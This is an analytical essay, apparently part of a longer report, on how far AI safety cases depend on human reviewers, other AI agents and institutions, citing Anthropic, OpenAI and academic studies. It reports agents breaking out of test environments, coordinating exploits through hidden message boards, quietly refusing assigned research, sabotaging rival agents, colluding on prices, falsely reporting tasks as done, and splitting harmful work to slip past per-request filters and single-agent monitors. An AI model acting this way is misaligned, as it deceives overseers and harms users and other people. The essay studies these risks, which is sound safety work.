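The best public data on supervision outside Anthropic comes from the company's own study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain et al., 2026), which looked at people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

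But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. McCain and colleagues think these users have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, and approving every step can become a reflex anyway. But a user who supervises by watching has to notice the problem without a prompt from the software.

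The study also sampled about a million actions by other companies' agents. Some human involvement was apparent in 73% of them. The share fell from 87% for the simplest goals to 67% for complicated ones, where a mistake would be harder to see. Claude made these judgements from limited information, and "involvement" could mean anything from careful review to a click.

These results partly support the August claim that outsiders are more cautious. Most actions had somebody nearby, and few were irreversible. But the data predates Mythos 5, and individual users were giving models more autonomy over time. Anthropic also admitted in February that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own staff did. The claim compares outsiders with Anthropic, one of the world's most enthusiastic users of AI, so it would become less true if other organisations caught up.

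Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. A safety case needs to include how much of that code a person has read, which the share written by AI doesn't show.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview, explains why supervision may get worse as models get better. More capable models choose less intuitive methods, which are harder to oversee casually, and people have a natural incentive to oversee them less.

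凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes a case from the August report in which Anthropic's researchers asked several agents to look for training data that could cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others joined it in refusing. After three days, a human supervisor noticed that the work was going slowly and then found out about the refusal.

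The supervisor noticed a delay, and no harm resulted. If the agents had kept up their pace but quietly done the job badly, which is the first of Anthropic's eight pathways, the supervisor would have had no delay to investigate.

### What experiments on reviewers found

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges on the screen, and some also had a computer that warned them of events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but when it failed to warn of an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

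Experts also follow wrong suggestions from AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience gave only partial protection.

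*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Researchers who add people to an AI system often assume that the combination will do better than either alone. In the experiments, that tended to happen when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, which suggests that people aren't very good at knowing when to overrule it.

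The experiments are good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence of its size in any particular office, so they don't give an error rate for code review at Anthropic. Students have little at stake, and a radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer. Engineers can run the code, ask a colleague or come back the next day, and a company can track which mistakes got through. But workplaces have deadlines, and serious faults are much rarer there than in an experiment, where 12 of the 50 mammograms might carry a wrong suggestion. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

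### A review team that can't keep up

Even reviewers with no bias at all have limited time. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes to a company's software each week, and 10 contain a serious fault. Reviewers read half of the changes and recognize 60% of the serious faults they see. They catch

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

of the faults, or 3 out of 10. Now suppose agents raise the output to 10,000 changes a week while the review team stays the same size. It still reads 500 changes, which is now 5% of the total:

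0.05 × 0.6 = 3%

If faults are as common as before, the team still catches 3, but 97 get through instead of 7. The reviewers are as careful as they were, and a test of their skill would still give 60%.

A smaller increase already matters. In February, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff how much Claude raised their productivity, and the median answer was 100%. If that meant twice as many changes to review, the team in the example would be down to 15%. (Sixteen people guessing about themselves is weak evidence, and productivity isn't the same as the number of changes.)

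Better models could make up for some of this by making fewer mistakes. To keep the number of missed faults at 7, the fault rate would have to fall to about one-fourteenth of its earlier level. The rate of ordinary bugs could well fall that far, but this would be little evidence about deliberate sabotage, because a model that makes few mistakes could still insert a fault on purpose.

Anthropic also has a good reply to the 3% figure. It argues that a saboteur would usually have to act many times, and that catching even a small share of attempts would lead staff to look for the rest. If the reviewers' chances of catching each fault are independent, the chance that they catch at least one is:

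| Faults the sabotage needs | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 14% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 78% |

A 3% catch rate is therefore fairly good protection against a plan that needs 50 separate faults, but almost none against a plan that needs one. The faults may not be independent, though, because a model that had learned which changes nobody reads could put all 50 in those changes. A reviewer who catches a fault also has to realize that it might be deliberate. Most bugs are accidents, so the natural response is to fix the bug without investigating further.

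A developer can measure both inputs by counting how many changes somebody opens and by planting known faults to see how many the reviewers find. If the safety case includes these two numbers, a later reader can check whether they still hold.

### AI reviewers and what they assume

AI can also do the reviewing. A model can read all 10,000 changes without getting tired, and it may be better at the job. McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticize code and found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

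False alarms can sharply reduce the number of faults a team catches. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 60 of the 100 faulty changes and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. That makes 555 flags, more than the 500 changes the team can read. If the team reads 500 of them at random and still recognizes 60% of the real faults, it catches about 32, which brings the rate back to where it started. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes, the team catches only about 17.

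So the reply can work, although 68 faults still get through each week with the better AI reviewer, compared with 7 originally. A company could avoid the bottleneck by letting the AI block changes itself, so that no person needs to notice anything.

A safety case that relies on AI reviewers makes several new assumptions. The AI has to recognize sabotage as well as ordinary bugs, and the experiment by McAleese and colleagues didn't test sabotage. It also mustn't miss the same faults as the model writing the code. Somebody then has to read the flags and be willing to believe them. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 records of agents' work a week after automatic filtering. In two of Anthropic's tests, that filter discarded most of the true alarms.

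Anthropic may already have moved from human to AI review for much of its code. In February, a person had to review every change before it entered a shared codebase, and Claude's review was an extra check that couldn't block anything. The August description covers reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers from it that people no longer do most of the internal code review. If he is right, one of the clearest assumptions made about people in February stopped holding within six months.

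### Critics of the August report, and Anthropic's answers

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports, but he found the August arguments weaker than he expected. In his sharpest objection, he asks, "are you sure you would notice?" Claude models had run about 141,000 times in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests before Anthropic learned of the three break-ins, and it found them only by reviewing the records after the Hugging Face incident.

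A defender could say that these were records of automated tests, which nobody was supposed to be watching live, whereas the fifth claim is about everyday use inside the company. That distinction is fair, but it shows that whether anyone notices depends a lot on where people are looking.

A later discovery strengthens the objection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found the incident only in August, after a first search that missed a set of records. The February argument that Opus 4.6 was safe relied partly on people noticing warning signs, but they had already missed this one. The break-in doesn't prove that the model had hidden goals, since the model had been told that the systems were simulated. But it does make the absence of observed warning signs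 weaker evidence that there were none.

Anthropic responded with a much wider search, scanning about 481 million records and having Claude review the 9.2 million that looked like they might involve the internet. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading 9.2 million records at five minutes each would need about 400 working years, so an AI reviewer was the only realistic option. The result is reassuring to the extent that Claude is good at recognizing misbehaviour by other Claude models.

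Mowshowitz raises other objections to the claims:

- Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, such as models breaking rules to finish a task. One more example might not alarm anybody, even if it belonged to a more dangerous pattern.
- If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, the oversight has already failed. He therefore rejects the claim that somebody is somewhat likely to stop the harm.
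- Anthropic thought of the eight pathways itself and prepared for them, so its success on those eight says little about one it hasn't thought of.

He would be inclined to rate the risk "medium", though he admits that nobody has strictly defined these words. Anthropic concedes part of this in its own report. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

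Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Report depend on what the company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing.

METR had much more access when it examined a different section, on AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Faster research also affects review, because the same number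 of people have more to check.

### When people stop doing the work themselves

Reviewers usually learn to recognize bad work by doing the work themselves. If society reorganized around AI and agents did most tasks, fewer people would get that practice, and both the 60% in the example and the share of changes that anybody reads would fall.

Some early evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. Across 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

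The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It followed only 19 doctors over a few months. Still, the doctors were experienced, and if AI did cause the drop, it happened quickly.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar software library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. Within the AI group, those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had just let it write the code. A single session can't show what happens over a career. People who will always have the assistant may not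 need everything the quiz tested, but reviewers do need to find errors, especially ones the assistant has made.

Anthropic sets the condition that no critical safety function runs without human experts who could spot serious problems. A company could keep the same number of people in the same roles and still stop meeting this condition as they lose practice or newcomers replace them. Airlines partly remedy the loss of practice by making pilots train in simulators for emergencies they rarely face when flying on autopilot. An AI developer could likewise have its reviewers do some of the work by hand and test them regularly with planted faults. This would slow down some of its best engineers, and its competitors might not accept the same delay.

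## Other AI agents: when the case covers one model at a time

A company that runs short of human reviewers can add AI ones. Suppose three of them check every change to its software, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If the three reviewers are copies of one model with identical blind spots, they all miss the same 10% of problems, and the company has paid for two reviewers that catch nothing the first one misses. Testing each reviewer separately gives a 10% miss rate whether or not they share blind spots.

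Most of the evidence in a safety case is gathered from one model at a time. It can all be correct without showing what happens when many agents work side by side. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, describes networks of agents that may be safe individually but dangerous collectively. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate although people needed them to stay independent. A reviewer also needs to know what causes a group to fail in these ways, because each cause undermines a different part of the argument.

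### When agents make the same mistakes

Real reviewers usually fall between the two extremes. If 5% of faults are invisible to all three reviewers, and each misses about another 5% through unrelated mistakes, together they miss slightly more than 5%. That is about fifty times what three independent reviewers would miss, and adding more copies hardly helps.

For two reviewers who each miss a share *p* of the faults, the share that both miss is

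*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle values come from forecasting research. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas people's errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers dropped questions whose answers might have been in the training data. They concluded that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

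Part of that correlation is probably due to the questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from separate work, and forecasting differs from code review, so the 7.9% only illustrates how large the effect could be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of this problem by measuring how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, perhaps because some wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models pick those. If this trend continues, a company that buys its monitor from a rival will get a less independent check as both companies' models improve.

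Anthropic doesn't yet take even that precaution for its main monitoring of internal agents. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 do the first check of other Claude models' work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. He notes that developers usually use a different model but rarely one from a different family.

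Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but are tempted to cheat, the agents all cheated at the same moment and lowered their total reward. These agents had nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

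Identical choices affect when failures happen as well as how many there are. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, and the mistakes are independent, there are about ten a day, and a team that can repair 20 a day will nearly always keep up. But if the agents all react badly to the same rare error message, there might be no mistakes for three months and then 1,000 in one day. The average is about ten a day in both cases, so a safety case that reports only the average doesn't distinguish between them.

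### Messages that pass between agents

Testers usually treat each run of a model as a fresh start, but in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another. OpenAI's researchers explained at a security conference in August 2026 that the agents had used filenames inside a compromised internal package manager as a message board. According to Anderson, agents picked up exploits that others had posted, and one reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

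It isn't clear how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson points out that an agent would have been unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task. The messages may therefore have encouraged bad behaviour that had begun without them.

In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anderson reports that agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. If agents in one run can affect those in another, the runs aren't independent. The 21% rate could then be too high or too low for an agent working alone, and the usual formulas for statistical confidence don't apply.

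Both incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards, but the refusal in Anthropic's August report happened during ordinary research. One agent wrote an objection in a shared notepad, and several others joined it. Mowshowitz adds that the agents were willing to improve known ways of causing misalignment but not to invent new ones. He thinks that declining was defensible and mainly faults Anthropic's process, which gave the agents no good way to refuse openly. But a bad idea could spread through a notepad the same way, and a test of one agent with an empty notepad couldn't have shown how many others would join in.

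An agent can send false messages without malicious intent. *Agents of Chaos* describes a three-week study of agents in a realistic deployment in February 2026. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. A person might check, but another agent may start the next task assuming the first is done.

Anthropic tested how well its models handle unreliable messages. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

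A second experiment showed that more scepticism isn't a complete solution. Four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that distrusts the others will ignore the one agent that has important information, so making agents more suspicious would improve results in the first experiment but worsen them in the second.

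Sharing information can also make a group more capable. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview agents found 266, while separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, both sets of agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation. But only 12 flaws were found by both, so a developer that tests agents separately might estimate the number of flaws fairly well and still miss most of the ones a group would find.

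More speculatively, Anderson also expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than the average agent, because an agent with a small goal can usually finish alone and has no reason to recruit others. OpenAI's agents are mixed evidence for this. They mostly looked for help after getting stuck, as he would predict, but the group never seems to have sought more than the answers to its test.

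### Competition for the same resources

In another of Anthropic's staged tests, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. One agent asking that often might be a nuisance, but a group of them made the system nearly useless, which could happen without any agent trying to cause it.

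Agents can also damage each other's work directly. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

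The models differed most in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. That is better than sabotage, but those users wouldn't have got what they asked for.

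Anthropic set up a conflict that no agent could win honestly, so these rates don't predict how often agents will fight in an ordinary office. But it designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. A developer that tested for sabotage with each agent alone on its own computer could run the test thousands of times without seeing this behaviour, because the agent would have no rival to sabotage.

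Mowshowitz describes an episode in the August report from ordinary work inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting new agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff discovered the agents after one of them deleted a batch of other people's jobs, apparently by accident, and they shut that agent down. If the cluster had had room for everyone's jobs, the unmonitored agents might have run for much longer.

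### Coordination without an agreement

Agents can also cause harm by cooperating with each other. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

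Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. If four sellers each pay 10 for a product and charge 15, and 100 customers divide evenly among the cheapest sellers, each seller earns 25 × 5 = 125. If one cuts its price to 14.99 and the others match it before anybody buys, that seller earns 25 × 4.99 = 124.75. Any seller that expects to be matched this quickly does better by leaving its price alone, even though customers pay 50% more than the product costs the sellers.

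A developer could test an agent for price-fixing by asking it to join a cartel and recording whether it refuses. The agent could pass this test and still keep prices high just by reading a public price list and setting its own price. People who do this without any agreement often break no competition law.

Training affects how badly agents treat each other. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training meant to protect the models from hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. A developer may therefore have to choose between training an agent to resist exploitation and keeping it from exploiting others.

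### Harm divided into harmless parts

Refusals and filters apply to one request at a time, so they can miss a harmful operation that is split across many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had exploited this weakness in an espionage campaign using Claude. One instance of Claude broke the work into tasks that looked benign, and other instances carried them out.

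For example, suppose a filter blocks any request with a suspicion score above 50 out of 100. An attacker's full plan would score 90, so he splits it into six requests, each of which would be normal from a network engineer. None scores above 20, so the filter correctly allows all six, and the attacker gets everything he asked for.

A developer can reduce the problem by examining an account's requests together, or by blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic does with much of biology. Neither helps much if the attacker gives two of the tasks to Claude, two to a rival's model and two to a model running on his own computer, because each developer then has at most a third of the evidence. Even when all the agents use one developer's model, the developer has to read their work as a whole. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail against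 this method. As far as he knows, all current monitors follow one agent at a time.

The same problem can affect good properties. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson writes that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that a group of individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. For example, if each agent stops when told but is also set up to restart any other agent that stops, an operator who shuts them down one by one would never finish.

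### What the developers' documents cover

Google DeepMind has acknowledged the problem but has not added it to its safety framework. Barrett and colleagues point out that Shah and colleagues (2025), writing for DeepMind, list structural risks from multiple agents among the dangers of advanced AI. The version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* that Barrett and colleagues reviewed covered misuse, misalignment and AI research, but not structural risks or combinations of its categories. Google's 2026 version still sets its thresholds by what a model can do.

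OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 also covers one model at a time. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but has no category for groups of agents. OpenAI does study the problem, and believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them so willing to follow each other into the Hugging Face attack. Its planned revision of the framework would be an obvious place to use that finding.

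Anthropic's August report goes further, mainly for the company's own agents. Anthropic monitors for attempts by a model to make other agents harder to observe, and the report discloses the two shared-workspace episodes. But each of its eight pathways to catastrophe starts with a misaligned Claude model, and none describes harm that arises from interactions between Claude and an agent somebody else built.

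The report's definitions also make group effects hard to see. As Mowshowitz quotes them, misalignment is a property of a specific computation by a model, and the total risk is the sum of the expected harm from all such computations. In the pricing example, it's hard to say which computation was misaligned. A reasonable person who understood the whole market might object to all of them, so the definition could perhaps cover them, but nobody could apply it by reading one agent's records. Adding up expected harms also works badly when the harm from one mistake depends on how many others happen the same day.

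Anderson thinks Anthropic's assessments of present risk are broadly reasonable, but that the company underestimates very widespread failures with a common cause. He expects many of its arguments to weaken as developers train more agents together. He found few tests of groups of agents in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The only ones he lists are Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

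### Arguing for the safety of a whole group

The alternative is to make the group the subject of the claim. A developer would state how many agents run together, what they share, how they can communicate and who can stop all of them at once. It would then test the group as well as its members:

| Mechanism | What a test of one agent measures | What a test of the group could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
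| Same mistakes | How many planted faults it misses | How many planted faults every agent misses |
| Spreading messages | Whether it obeys a harmful instruction | How many agents a planted message reaches, and whether any of them reports it |
| Competition | How it behaves with a resource to itself | How many jobs get done as more agents join |
| Tacit coordination | Whether it refuses to join a cartel | How far prices rise when sellers can see each other's |
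| Divided harm | Whether it refuses the whole task | Whether a monitor with everyone's records recognizes the task |

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test groups of agents for dangerous abilities, run open-ended simulations, and study how well these match real deployments. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) focus instead on the agents' environment. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They propose keeping such agents in controlled markets, partly or wholly closed off from the human economy, with rules for transactions, reputations that follow each agent, and records that people can audit.

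Anthropic reaches a similar view from its experiments. People have courts, reputations and peer review to catch misplaced trust, and agents so far have no equivalent. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules might have helped in its job-queue test. But the message board in the Hugging Face incident was also a kind of forum, so a developer that provides one has to read what agents post there.

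An obvious objection is that no single developer can make a case for the whole group, because it doesn't know which other agents its model will meet and can't inspect or stop them. Testing every combination is also impossible. Ten models can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, even ignoring versions, scaffolds and the number of copies of each.

This is right about the open internet, but it doesn't excuse developers from testing the agents they run themselves. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents that shared a notepad, deleted other jobs or left messages in filenames belonged to the company and ran on computers it controlled. Each developer could have tested those groups, and still can.

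A developer can make promises about its own agents that hold however other companies' agents behave. It can limit how often its agents request a shared resource, train them to treat a stranger's message as information and not as an instruction, and give each one an identity that appears in other companies' records. A request limit could have prevented the flood in Anthropic's test, where every agent was Anthropic's, but it wouldn't stop a flood from other companies' agents. None of these promises would stop agents from matching prices, because agents that do so are already behaving as their owners want.

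Someone other than the model's developer has to argue for the safety of whatever a single-model case leaves out, and the best candidate is whoever runs the platform where the agents interact. Aviation divides the work this way. A manufacturer shows that its aircraft is fit to fly, but air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, which testing one aircraft can't do. A marketplace, code-hosting site or cloud provider could likewise make a safety case for its own platform, covering how many agents it admits, how it detects messages spreading from agent to agent, and how it would shut everything down.

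In a society reorganized around AI, most interactions would be between agents with different owners, and developers could make less of the safety case alone. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 499,500 among 1,000. Many of these interactions would happen where nobody is in charge, such as over email or between two companies' servers. For these, a developer can only record what kinds of agents it assumed its model would encounter and check whether that assumption still holds.

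## Governments, rivals and regulators: when the case relies on institutions

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists governments' caution about new technology among the reasons its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although a developer can't test a government the way it can test its own agents. Most developers leave assumptions like this unstated, but Anthropic wrote this one down and described what evidence would make it doubt its argument.

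### How a model could mislead a government

The last of Anthropic's eight pathways is "decision sabotage". A model that helps decide which information and ideas reach important officials could steer the government towards the model's own ends, such as getting more access. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains after setting aside the use of its models at frontier AI developers. The pathway was also the last of nine in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*.

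To succeed, the model would have to make strategic choices about what to show officials and their advisers, over many conversations, without being obvious. Anthropic gives three reasons to think this won't happen:

- The model has no consistent goal that would lead it to try. Anthropic rates this as a strong mitigating factor and finds it "largely sufficient" to rule out the risk.
- Governments use the models in more limited ways than Anthropic does. They adopt new technology slowly, legislatures especially, and AI models don't have a reputation for being highly reliable. Anthropic rates this as moderate.
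- The officials using the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing something clumsy or inexplicable. Anthropic rates this as weak.

Anthropic includes government caution in a table of "load-bearing" claims that could plausibly fail. Even if the model's lack of harmful goals is nearly enough by itself, caution matters because an adversary could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one unlikely. However, it has "limited visibility into government use", which makes it harder to test the model in realistic enough conditions to catch a backdoor. Its evidence about how the model's goals might differ in government settings comes from a few "very lightweight" assessments. If testing missed a backdoor, caution would be the main protection left, because the monitoring is weak.

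Officials would struggle to notice a subtle bias. Suppose a model prepares the briefings for 1,000 decisions between two options, and officials would normally choose the first option half the time. If the model slants its summaries just enough to raise that to 52%, officials will choose the first option about 520 times rather than 500. Chance alone often moves such a count by 16 or more in either direction, so an auditor would see nothing unusual.

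With 10,000 decisions the count would be about 5,200, which is four standard deviations above normal. An auditor could detect that, but only by knowing what officials would have chosen without the model, and nobody can supply that comparison once every department uses it.

### A condition that depends on being told

In February, Anthropic assumed that no major government relied on Claude enough for the model to "heavily influence high-stakes decisions". It would doubt its argument if it got credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed was relying on any system based on a language model to that extent.

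The argument depends on governments being cautious about letting AI models shape their decisions, so it was sensible to include other companies' models. A government that already lets a rival's model shape its decisions is no longer cautious in this way, and it could quickly switch to Claude.

The weakness is that the condition depends on what Anthropic finds out. A ministry could come to rely on a model without telling anyone, and the condition would not be met until Anthropic learned about it. "Heavily" also has no numerical threshold, so a government that delegates slightly more each year might never clearly meet the condition.

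Another condition in the same table does have a number. Anthropic's argument is in doubt if a new model is used somewhere that one of the pathways clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility into what the model does. The wording leaves unclear whether those staff must work for Anthropic. This matters a lot on a classified network, where 25 government engineers might see the model's work while almost nobody at Anthropic does.

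Little public evidence shows how much governments rely on language models. Anthropic offers a version of Claude to US national security customers, and in February it expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 substantially. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. A month later, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI assistant called Diella the title of minister and, at least in name, responsibility for public procurement.

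*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI that profiles prisoners and recognizes faces in public places. These systems affect people's lives, but they aren't necessarily language models, and they don't brief ministers.

None of this shows that a major government has met Anthropic's condition, but it isn't strong evidence that none has. The Joint Committee found that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and the uses that would matter most here, in defence and intelligence, are secret.

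By August, Anthropic was arguing more broadly that outsiders in general use its models less, and more cautiously, than it does. None of the eight main claims in the August version mentions governments or sets a level of reliance at which the argument would stop applying. The premise therefore covers more people and is harder to disprove. February's condition had faults, but it gave readers something specific to check, and any later report that relies on outsiders' caution should include it.

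Governments are better placed than Anthropic to do the checking. A ministry knows which decisions a model feeds into, and it could keep having staff write a random sample of briefings without AI, so that an auditor has something to compare the model's briefings with. This would take staff time, and saving staff time is usually why the ministry uses AI.

### Claude inside rival laboratories

Anthropic's seventh pathway is about other companies that can train frontier models. If their researchers use Claude for important work, Claude could sabotage that research much as it could sabotage Anthropic's own. A rival might then release a dangerous model because Claude had secretly sabotaged the rival's safety tests.

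Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic thinks this probably prevents large, long-running deployments for that purpose, but privacy limits how well it can enforce the rule, and it rates the protection as weak. Elsewhere in the report it expects that some frontier developers will use Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree. (That needn't break the terms, since a company that trains models also has ordinary software to write.)

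The other two supports are again the model's lack of harmful goals and the chance that the people using it would notice. Anthropic describes that chance in almost the same words for rivals and governments, but rates it moderate for rivals and weak for governments without explaining why. Perhaps AI researchers are more likely to recognize odd code than officials are to recognize odd advice.

In automated tests, Claude models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other frontier developers. Anthropic calls this evidence anecdotal and says it falls well short of a tendency to sabotage. Still, a model's attitude to the organisation using it could matter more at a rival than at Anthropic, and Anthropic can see much less of what happens there.

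Anthropic's argument about its own model depends partly on how carefully its competitors supervise their staff and tools, and a competitor has no obligation to tell Anthropic if that supervision gets worse.

### When a rival's release lowers the bar

Rivals also affect a safety case by releasing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A footnote in a 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed something similar.

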